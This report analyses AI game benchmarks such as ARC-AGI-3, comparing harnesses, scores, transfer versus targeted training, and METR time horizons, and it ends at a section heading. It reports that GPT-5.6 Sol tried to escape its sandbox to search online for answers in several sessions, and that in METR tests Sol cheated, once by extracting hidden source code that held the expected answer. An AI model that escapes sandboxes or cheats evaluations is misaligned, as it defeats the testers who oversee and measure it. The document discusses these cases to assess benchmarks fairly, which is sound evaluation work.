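Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building AI agents. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, three AWS employees used the toolkit to run PRO-LONG's loop with three models on the public games (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026).

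| Model | Runs | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model | 3 | 6.78% to 8.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46.82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 96.87%, 98.33% and 99.95% |

The runs also differed in their prompts and other settings, so Wu and colleagues do not attribute the gap in results to any single factor. Still, no plausible change of prompt would take Qwen from 8% to 97%. A harness like this lets a capable model use its abilities, but it cannot make up for a weaker model's poor reasoning.

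Before the run that scored 99.95%, the team removed its assumptions about the games from the prompt. The remaining prompt named the actions without explaining them, and contained no mention of a character to control or a goal to reach. Opus 5 cleared all 183 levels in that run. One run is too few to show that removing the assumptions helped, but it does show that Opus 5 could clear every level without them.

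An even simpler setup gave a similar result. According to 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 the coding agent Claude Code, a command for making moves, and a log. He wrote no ARC-specific code. Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 games and scored 96.2%, or 99.3% with two attempts at each game. The whole run cost $540.

Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, including one to read the board in every game and search functions in 23 games. It wrote a working simulator for only nine games. Modelling the whole game, as Schema does, therefore seems to be one of several useful approaches, and Opus 5 could decide for itself when to use it.

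GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same setup and used about three times as many actions. In seven of its 25 sessions, it tried to escape the sandbox and look for answers online. The sandbox had no internet access, but the attempts show why testers need to isolate a model when solutions to the games are public.

### What the models kept from one level to the next

Because the AWS agent stored all its knowledge in files, Wu and colleagues could trace what it did with each idea. The researchers treated every new level as a new task. Across the seven runs, the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a level change. Scripts ran or imported other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those times involved a script from an earlier level.

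Most scripts mixed the game's rules with details of one level, which made them hard to reuse on other levels. In sp80, for example, the simulator for level 5 fixed the board at 19 rows and 19 columns, so it was useless on level 6, which had a different board. In su15, the agent wrote a new simulator for level 6 that kept five functions from the old one and replaced four. The five it kept described how the game worked, and the four it replaced described the pieces, the pursuers, the player's disc and the winning condition on the previous level.

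Rewriting a program this way forces the model to separate general rules from facts about one layout. It did not always succeed, and the most damaging errors came from numbers that were right on one level but wrong on the next. The agent fixed this by turning each such number into an input that it had to supply again each time.

The written notes had no such remedy. The agent added corrections but never deleted old claims, so contradictions built up that it had to resolve by checking the log. An earlier version of the agent, which kept its memory only in prose, had condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed this under "confirmed mechanics", and treated it as true from then on, as Claude did with its false notes in Pokémon.

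### Why a perfect public score proves little

None of the leading public scores has the status of an official result.

| System | Model | Public score | Attempts behind the score | Who checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schema | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Second try on weak games | Self-reported; Fox and colleagues rescored the released runs |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 97.4% | Better of two runs | Self-reported |
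| Strands Agents | Opus 5 | 99.95% | Highest of three differing runs | Self-reported; the team promised an official scorecard |
| NVIDIA's AVO | Opus 5 | 100% | Not stated | Reported by Strands Agents |

The AVO figure comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which does not name the set of games AVO played. It was almost certainly the public set, since outside teams cannot run their own harnesses on the semi-private games. Strands Agents says that it published its code and NVIDIA did not, which makes the AVO result harder to reproduce.

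Strands Agents also compares its 99.95% score with Opus 5's official 30.16%, and 新智元 makes the same comparison for Berman's result. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect of the harness, because the official score comes from the harder semi-private games.

Independent checking would not solve the main problem, because an official scorecard can confirm that an agent made the winning moves without showing how it found them. The foundation's replay program, for example, gets a perfect public score by repeating recorded human moves, without using a language model or learning anything.

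ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what appears to be the same program, under the name "Human Intelligence Harness", with a score of 95.3%. ARC Prize revised many of the public games on the date of that entry, which may explain why the score is below 100%. The leaderboard accepts only general-purpose, reproducible systems from outside teams, but ARC Prize does not normally verify their public scores.

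Knowledge of the games can get into a harness in less obvious ways than a list of recorded moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. Its score shows that it could follow good instructions, but ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a player can succeed without them.

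A developer can have a similar effect without writing a manual. If an agent fails on a public game, the developer can watch the replay, change the prompt or add a tool, and run it again. After 50 rounds, the harness may contain a lot of human knowledge about the 25 games, even if its code names none of them.

### The Duke harness and strategies supplied by people

Before the launch, the foundation tried to measure this problem. It had researchers build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The Duke team's harness, a forerunner of PRO-LONG, let the model search its past moves with Python code. With it, the model solved the three known games in about as many actions as people needed.

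The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores with a specially engineered harness are a poor measure of progress, because success on the games its designers saw does not carry over to others.

The two examples don't fully support that conclusion. Neither game was among the three the researchers had seen, so the result on tr87 is a case of a harness helping with an unfamiliar game. Bp35 is also unusually difficult for people, whereas half the human testers finished tr87, according to ARC Prize. When AWS later ran Opus 5 in PRO-LONG's loop, the model cleared every public level, including bp35's. Opus 4.6's failure on bp35 was probably due at least as much to the model as to the harness.

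The test shows that one model's score can depend almost entirely on whether the supplied strategy suits the game. Someone who sees only the 97.1% score cannot tell how much of it is due to the designers' choice of strategy.

Later experiments suggest that strong models need less of this help. Opus 5 scored about as well with a log and basic tools as earlier models did with elaborate instructions. But general tools don't guarantee success. In May, the foundation's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program with memory and code execution, scored only 5.2% on the public games.

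### The competition on hidden games

The foundation's 2026 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle avoids most of these problems by scoring programs on the 55 fully private games. ARC Prize opened it on 25 March, closed submissions on 2 November, and required entrants who wanted to qualify for prizes to publish their solutions.

The winning programs run offline, so entrants use open models that they can run locally instead of GPT-6 or Claude. The official template used GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The three leading teams in June chose models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 27 gigabytes of memory.

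The first milestone prize, worth $37,500, covered open-source entries submitted by 30 June. Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich, took first place with The Duck, built on Qwen 3.6 27B. ARC Prize explains that The Duck turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model writes code to examine them, makes a move, sees the result and continues. The model can view the board as a picture or as text, or use a tool to zoom in on one region.

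When the conversation gets too long, The Duck deletes the oldest messages. The same method, called rolling truncation, hurt Sol in the official harness, but The Duck can presumably keep important facts in its Python variables. Tufa Labs found that handmade tools made the model play worse. It attributed its gains to using images and to better underlying models.

The other two winners used Gemma-4-31B, which looked at pictures of the board and picked its next actions without writing code. The third-placed program, forge, could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. Its author found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden ones.

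According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, came second. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won first place in the separate paper competition.

Tufa Labs had four months after the milestone to change its program, so the winning version may have differed a lot from The Duck. If it still used a model of similar size, its score is remarkable, because the AWS team got only 7% to 8% on easier games with a newer Qwen model of that size. A better harness or training on similar games could account for some of the difference. A team from NVIDIA used a similar training approach to win the foundation's 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only four billion parameters. The team generated artificial puzzles and trained the model further during the test.

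### What a specialist's score implies

Tufa Labs' program, The Duck, scored 72.56%, slightly higher than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly scored in the Standard harness. These scores can't be used to rank the two systems, because they come from different sets of games and The Duck could run code while Astra could not. Even if a fair comparison gave the same result, it would not show that The Duck is as general as Astra, because The Duck is a program for playing ARC-AGI-3 and Astra is a general-purpose model.

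A system can outscore another on ARC-AGI-3 games without being more general. In summer 2025, Tufa Labs won the benchmark's preview competition with StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games by trying such actions until some worked. Frontier models, which are more general, scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, though the games and scoring had changed by then.

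The 2026 result is better evidence of learning than the preview result, because the final scoring heavily penalises blind search. The games are also hidden, so a program can't rely on stored solutions, and one that scores 72.56% must be able to work out many games its makers have never seen. The score doesn't show whether the program could do this outside the benchmark's format of small coloured grids, a few keys and levels that build on each other.

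One could test this by giving the winning Tufa program a different kind of unfamiliar game, such as a new text adventure with hidden rules or a 3D puzzle game, and changing only what is needed to connect the program to the game. If it scored near zero while a frontier model with a similar ARC-AGI-3 score still did well, that would show that their ARC-AGI-3 scores came from different abilities.

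## Transfer or targeted training: the cases compared

A developer could have trained a model for any of the games covered so far. The cases differ mainly in what the model could have memorised and what its harness supplied.

| Case | What the model could have memorised | What the harness supplied | What the developer could have trained on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | Story and places | Map, tile data, helpers for routes and boulders | The game itself | Finished in May 2025 |
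| Claude Opus 4.7, Pokémon Red | Story and places | Location, walkable squares, notes | The game itself | Finished in May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Pokémon FireRed | Story and places | Screenshots, probably some memory | The game itself | Finished by July 2026 |
| Several models, Baba Is You | Published solutions, though the logs show almost no recall | Board as text, undo | The game itself | Up to 14 of 15 Lake levels |
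| Frontier models, Slay the Spire | Cards and strategy, but not the random deals | In some setups, the game state as text | The game itself | Over 90% wins at the easiest setting |
| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | Rules and strategy, but not the random levels | Source code to consult, tools the model wrote | The game itself | Won on the third attempt |
| Claude Opus 5, public ARC-AGI-3 games | Possibly solutions posted since March | Log and coding tools | The games themselves | Up to 99.95% |
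| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | Nothing, unless the games leaked | The model's own notes, or its own reasoning and summaries | Similar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, fully private ARC-AGI-3 games | Nothing | A program built for the benchmark | Similar games | 72.56% |

For frontier models, Astra's result on the semi-private games is the most informative. The model could hardly have memorised those games, and neither harness gave it any information about them. Astra may have worked them out with abilities it learned on other tasks, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games, with or without the benchmark in mind.

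### The case for targeted training

The ARC Prize Foundation made the main argument for targeted training months before Astra's result. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can reliably automate a type of task if the model's training data covers the subject well and a program can check the answers. Contest mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and AI systems did extremely well at both in 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* describes models as still "bound to task-specific training", although they now learn ways of reasoning about a type of task instead of memorising examples of it.

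On this view, Astra's score would mainly show that OpenAI's training had covered games like these. But the argument is hard to test. Outsiders can't independently measure what the training covered, so supporters of the argument can explain any success by saying that the training must have covered the subject. The successes may also cluster in checkable subjects partly because researchers can measure success there.

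ARC Prize also says that people's reasoning, unlike that of models, is not tied to knowledge in this way. That claim is too strong, because ARC-AGI-3 itself assumes that players know about objects, symmetry and gravity, and someone who has played many puzzle games would probably do better than someone who has never played one. After testing Astra, the foundation called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not say how much of the progress came from training on similar tasks.

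### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of green for 3 and magenta for 6 is more direct evidence that the model had absorbed ARC material. The puzzles use ten numbers, and a model that matched ten colours to them at random would get both of these right only once in 90 tries, so coincidence is unlikely.

The colour code is much weaker evidence that Google trained for the test on purpose. The foundation had published hundreds of puzzles that anyone could copy and discuss online, so a model could have learned the code from ordinary web data. ARC Prize (2025) believed that this kind of overfitting helped models solve the puzzles but was not sure how much. A model that knows the code has probably also seen many ARC puzzles with their solutions, which could help a lot, although knowing that 3 means green does not itself reveal a puzzle's rule.

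Testers could estimate part of this effect by shuffling the numbers in the private puzzles. The logic of each puzzle would stay the same, so a large drop in the score would show that the model relied on the familiar notation. The evidence concerns a Google model and an earlier benchmark, so it does not show whether OpenAI trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

### How a developer could train on lookalike games

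A developer could prepare a model for the private games without access to them. It could start by asking a model to write small grid games as programs. In one, a gate might open only after the player rotates a block to match the gate's shape. A checking program would discard games that random play can win or that a search program cannot solve.

The model would then play each remaining game many times. The developer would train it on its reasoning from the wins, favouring wins that took few moves, before moving on to harder games.

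A developer can start training with a model that rarely wins. If the model wins 2% of its attempts at a game, it has an 87% chance of winning at least once in 100 attempts, and the developer can train it on those wins. The games also run quickly. The foundation built its own engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, so a million moves would take less than 17 minutes, not counting the model's thinking time.

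This kind of preparation worked on the older puzzles. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificial puzzles and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Chollet and Knoop's report also describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters and no general pre-training, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A network that small cannot hold a conversation or write software, so a fairly high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not require general ability.

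A related method has also worked for video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that learned new skills in unfamiliar 3D worlds without further human demonstrations. One AI model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another model scored the attempts. The method would be easier to apply to ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because its games show exactly when a player has won.

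The hard part would be making the games varied. The foundation's own designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it. A model asked for a million games might produce many variations on keys and gates and miss most of what is in the private set.

But practice on lookalike games could also teach habits that help with almost any game in the format. The model might learn to try each key once, compare the frames before and after, treat the first level as a tutorial, and expect each later level to add something new. In the early replays, Opus 4.7 often discovered what a key did but failed to connect it with the goal, a kind of mistake that thousands of practice games might correct. The private games' unusual rules would not protect the benchmark against this kind of preparation.

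### The case for transfer, and its gaps

Because the games were private, leaked solutions are still an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol scored between 0.2% and 7.8% when the foundation tested them, so they rarely got far into a game. If OpenAI had kept the semi-private games that passed through its servers during those tests, the records would contain mostly early levels, which count for little in the score. They could have helped OpenAI design practice games, but they could not have supplied the solutions behind a score of 99.9%.

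An older model provides better evidence of transfer. Claude Opus 4.6 was available when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, and only three of the public games had appeared in the 2025 preview, so Anthropic had little opportunity to train the model on the other 22. Opus 4.6 later averaged 42.4% on the public games with PRO-LONG, which gave it a searchable log and coding tools. Much of that score probably came from abilities the model had learned elsewhere, although Anthropic could have trained it on imitations of the preview games, and PRO-LONG's builders had worked with the benchmark.

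The gradual gains in Pokémon are also weak evidence for transfer, because they count against heavy training on the game but not light training. They also don't show how the models improved at ARC-AGI-3, where Claude's score in the Standard harness rose from 1.5% to 30.2% in under two months.

A jump like that might look like the result of targeted training, but it could also come from a modest general improvement. If a model has a 60% chance of clearing each of seven successive levels, it will finish the game about 3% of the time. At 90% per level, it will finish 48% of the time:

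$$0.6^7 \approx 0.03 \qquad 0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

The levels are not independent, and an unfinished game still earns some points. But the calculation shows why a score can rise suddenly when the underlying ability improves more smoothly.

Models also improved at several very different games at about the same time. Fable 5 and Sol finished FireRed and did well at Baba Is You. Astra won NetHack, completed Portal, beat one of Balatro's hardest challenges and often got a perfect score in Earthborne Rangers. Training on small coloured grids alone would not explain all these results well.

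The distinction between transfer and targeted training blurs if a developer has trained a model on many kinds of games. A model that practises on thousands of varied games and then succeeds at a new kind has transferred what it learned, much as an experienced human player would. Under Chollet's definition, testers should still account for the practice, because the model needed far more experience than a person to acquire the skill.

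### New text games with misleading rules

If Astra and Opus 5 had learned only to play grid games, they should do poorly at unfamiliar games in another format. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of this with 20 new text games, released in October. The player gets a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to discover the rest, including some rules that contradict common sense. In one game, hard work does not lead to promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps.

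Each model played most games five times and five harder games ten times, and the researchers repeated this in three separate trials. The models could carry records from one game to the next, but their weights did not change. All of them used OpenCode, a coding agent with file and command-line tools. These are some of the results, on a normalised scale:

| Player | Average peak score | Average score over all games played |
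| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 |

The best human reached a higher peak than any model, but Opus 5.5, Astra and Opus 5 had higher average scores. The peak comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers selected the best human by peak score.

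Another comparison shows that the models were learning during play. Opus 5 was tested with two simple methods, one that let it read complete records of its earlier games and one that carried nothing over between games. Its average score was 48.2 with the records and 36.6 without them. Between the early and late games, its score rose by 11.4 points with the records and fell by 5.1 without them, a difference that prior knowledge alone would not produce.

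The models could also apply what they had learned to new situations, though with more difficulty. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed each time while the rules stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes learned more slowly in these games, and that weaker models tended to slow down more. Learning a rule did not always lead to a good strategy. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but failed to plan ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

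The text-game results fit those from ARC-AGI-3 fairly well. Opus 5 beat Sol by 17.5 points on the text games, and it had also clearly beaten Sol in Jeremy Berman's setup on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra and Opus 5 were almost level on the text games, although Astra had scored twice as high as Opus 5 in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. With a log, Opus 5 scored almost perfectly on the public games, which suggests that much of its disadvantage in the Standard harness came from having so little memory.

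The ability to learn new games was uneven, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost 14 points below the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on the text games, despite being among the best models on the Lake levels of Baba Is You.

These results make it unlikely that the ability behind Astra's and Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 scores is confined to grid games, but they do not rule out broad training on interactive games. Although Li and colleagues invented the particular rules, a developer could easily generate other text games with hidden rules for training.

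### What developers have said about their training

Developers' general descriptions of training do not show whether a model was trained on similar games. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning could include games, mathematics, office work or all of these. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra describes the model's notes and tools in detail but does not discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

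Engadget reported in 2025 that Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Pokémon. That report predates Opus 5 and Fable 5 by more than a year, so it cannot show how Anthropic trained those models.

Google has been more open about training on games, but for a separate agent. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a growing collection of games that Google DeepMind uses, in partnership with their developers, to build its SIMA agents. A newer partnership covers the EVE games, including one in which the rules of the world can change. Moufarek and Bolton do not say whether Google also uses games to train its general-purpose Gemini models. SIMA 2 began as a Gemini model and was then trained further on games, but this does not imply that the game data was used to train Gemini itself.

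The foundation's policy cannot fill this gap. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the official leaderboard should report systems without special preparation for the benchmark and discount gains from direct targeting as far as possible. But the foundation tests models through an API, so it cannot see their training data and has to rely largely on what developers say about it.

A developer could disclose useful information about its training without publishing the data. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. Developers could similarly state whether training included the public ARC-AGI-3 games, imitations of them, or other interactive puzzles.

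### Experiments where the training is known

Researchers have studied transfer more directly by training small models on a game and then testing them on something else. For *lmgame-Bench*, they took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained one copy on Sokoban and another on Tetris. Both games were simplified. Sokoban had one box on a board of six by six squares, and Tetris had a board of four by four squares and two kinds of block that could not rotate. These are some of the results, in percent:

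| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop, an online shopping task | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

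Sokoban training clearly helped with Tetris. Tetris training raised the Sokoban score by only two percentage points, or about five puzzles out of 256, which could easily be chance. Neither kind of training improved the model's mathematics, where it already did well, and both trained copies got worse at database queries.

The researchers attribute the gains to spatial reasoning and planning, but the results on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, suggest that planning may have improved less than this implies. The test presented the same 156 configurations as tables and in words. After Sokoban training, the model solved 46 as tables, up from 14, and 100 in words, down from 101. Better planning should have helped in both formats, so the model may mainly have become better at reading positions in a grid.

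The shopping result needs another explanation, since WebShop has no grid. Training and testing used the same style of prompt, so the model may have learned to work through a task over several turns and format its actions correctly. That is useful transfer, but more modest than learning to plan.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on arcade-style games could improve a model's mathematics. They used two tasks to train a version of the same Qwen model that accepts images. In Snake, two snakes competed for apples on a ten-by-ten board. In Rotation, the model received two views of an object and had to determine whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Each task had 36,000 examples, and the model received a reward for correct answers.

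After training on both games, the model's average score on mathematics problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its geometry score rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. This training included no worked solutions or equations, so at first sight the result is good evidence that skills from games can carry over to mathematics.

However, the Snake prompts contained advice written by GPT-4o, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Xie and colleagues also trained models on Snake without this advice and with other changes:

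| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | Questions about scenes of 3D objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| With advice | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Without advice | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| With random answers marked as correct | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| By imitating answers instead of earning rewards | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

Without the advice, the gain in mathematics almost disappeared and the gain in geometry fell by half, so the advice accounts for much of the apparent transfer from Snake to mathematics. The large gain on 3D scenes remained, and it depended on meaningful rewards, because random ones had almost no effect. But this gain may not be specific to Snake, because several similar models that other researchers had trained on mathematics or visual reasoning also scored around 80% on those questions.

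Xie and colleagues also tested their model on seven Atari games it had not trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. The total makes the improvement look broader than it was, because about 90% of the gain came from Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, which award many more points than some of the other games. The model's score fell from nine to zero in Breakout and did not change in Pong.

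SIMA 2 more directly tests whether a model can learn from some commercial games and play others. Google DeepMind trained a small Gemini model on human play from seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. It then used reinforcement learning in the same worlds. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, with no data from the game's memory.

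The researchers kept two test games out of SIMA 2's reinforcement learning. One is ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, released in early access in 2024. The other is Minecraft, where the test has 50 tasks, each run from 15 different starting conditions. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reports that SIMA 2 did significantly better than its predecessor, SIMA 1, on both. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius calls SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

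This is good evidence that skills such as moving around, using menus and gathering resources can carry over between games. But ASKA has much in common with Valheim, another Viking survival game, and Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft. SIMA 2 also receives instructions such as "Gather wood", so these tests, unlike ARC-AGI-3, do not require it to work out the goal. The comparison with SIMA 1 cannot isolate the effect of training on games, because SIMA 2 is built on a far more capable model.

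These experiments suggest that skills transfer best between tasks with a similar format, and that an apparent new skill can partly be a better way of reading the task or answering it. Training on similar games could therefore plausibly raise an ARC-AGI-3 score. However, the trained models were much smaller than Astra or Opus 5, and larger models may transfer skills more widely.

### How to tell the explanations apart

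One useful test needs only data that the foundation probably already has. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the fewest moves needed by someone who knows the rules from the fewest moves any person took on a first attempt. The difference is roughly the number of moves that exploration takes. Suppose a level takes 12 moves with full knowledge, the best newcomer took 20, and the human baseline is 30. Astra used 51.7% fewer moves than the baseline on average, which would be about 15 here, leaving only about three for finding out how the level works.

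A single result like this would mean little, because a player can guess correctly and later levels require less exploring. But if a model came close to the minimum on the first level of almost every game, it probably had prior information about the games or extensive practice with similar ones. ARC Prize compared Astra with the median human, which does not show how close Astra came to the minimum.

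Testers could also change the format of the games while keeping their demands the same. For example, they might use a hexagonal board, or have the player discover a machine's rules by typing commands. If people did equally well on both versions but a model fell from 95% to 30%, most of its original score would depend on familiarity with the format. If it fell only to 90%, targeted training on ARC-style games would be a poor explanation for its original score.

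The most decisive experiment requires control over the model's training. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, but remove all game-like tasks from one copy's reinforcement learning. If both copies did about equally well on ARC-AGI-3, the score would have come mainly from other training. If the copy without games did much worse, the developer could add back different kinds of games one at a time, starting with those least like the benchmark. This would show whether the model needed practice on coloured grids or could learn enough from, say, card games and text adventures. Ordinary web data would still include some material about games, but it would be the same for both copies.

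## Whether game results tracked ability at other long tasks

Models' game results did not reliably track their ability at other long tasks in 2025 and 2026, though they should if games measure general competence. In spring 2026, models that could complete software tasks lasting a working day scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By autumn some models scored near 100%, but none could do any of the tasks Epoch AI drew from its own work to the standard it expects of employees.

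### Game results beside results elsewhere

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability at long tasks with what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If the curve uses the logarithm of human time, it has the form

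$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$. With a horizon of 12 hours and $\beta = 1$, it would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard a task is, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

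| Model | Game results | Result elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Finished Pokémon Red, August 2025 | Time horizon of 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Stuck in Victory Road in Pokémon Red | Time horizon of about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stuck in Victory Road; 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 | Time horizon of about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished Pokémon FireRed; 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 | Time horizon of about 11 hours, or over 270 if cheating counts |
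| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% or 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements |

(Where ARC-AGI-3 has two scores, the second is with the Provider Adapter. Epoch AI changed its tests between the GPT-6 Astra result and the other two.)

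The time horizons are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few very long tasks. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for Sol when it counted every attempt to cheat as a failure, and 71 hours when it left those attempts out. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR does not consider any of its figures for Sol robust. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

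These figures cannot rank Opus 4.6 against Sol. They do show that both models could complete software tasks that take a person several hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

### Why a long game is not one long task

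GPT-5 finished a game that takes a person about 26 hours, although its time horizon was under two and a half hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about five times as long but spent months in the last cave. GPT-5's harness gave it more help, which explains part of the difference, but the game's structure also matters.

METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could split them up. Pokémon falls between a set of separate problems like that and a single long task. Its areas depend on each other, but badges and items are permanent, and losing a battle sets the player back only a little. Suppose the game consists of 26 obstacles that each take a person an hour, and a model has a 50% chance of passing an obstacle on each attempt. With unlimited retries, it will almost certainly finish, taking about 52 attempts on average. If one failure ended the game,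 it would finish about once in 67 million tries.

Retries help only if the model has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Opus 4.6 could retry the boulder puzzles without limit, but it did not recognise the switches as switches. A time horizon averages over many tasks, so a model can have a long time horizon and still fail some of them completely. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Finishing Pokémon, by contrast, requires getting past every compulsory obstacle, so one persistent weakness can stop a model that is very capable in other ways.

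### Spring 2026: day-long software tasks and scores under 1%

METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

One explanation is that the two tests require different abilities. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks, and they are in fields well covered in models' training data.

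The test conditions also differed greatly. METR gives the model tools, tries it on a small practice set, and adjusts the harness to fix failures that don't reflect the model's ability. The ARC Prize Foundation's minimal setup has no tools and deletes old messages. With tools and a searchable log, Opus 4.6 later did far better on the easier public games. The lost memory and missing tools therefore probably explain much of the spring mismatch, but the public score isn't enough to tell how much.

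The low scores show that skill at long software tasks did not guarantee success in an unfamiliar environment when the model had poor memory, but they are weak evidence that models could not learn new rules at all. A fair comparison would run the same model on both tests twice, once with a good harness and once with a minimal one. If deleting old messages also cut the model's time horizon on software tasks from 12 hours to one, the ARC-AGI-3 score would be much weaker evidence of a specific weakness in learning new games.

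Sol's result is even stranger, because it had solved an old problem in graph theory but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's experiment suggests that lost memory explains only part of the low score. A proof in graph theory starts from a stated problem and exact definitions, neither of which ARC-AGI-3 provides.

### Autumn 2026: near-perfect play and unfinished office work

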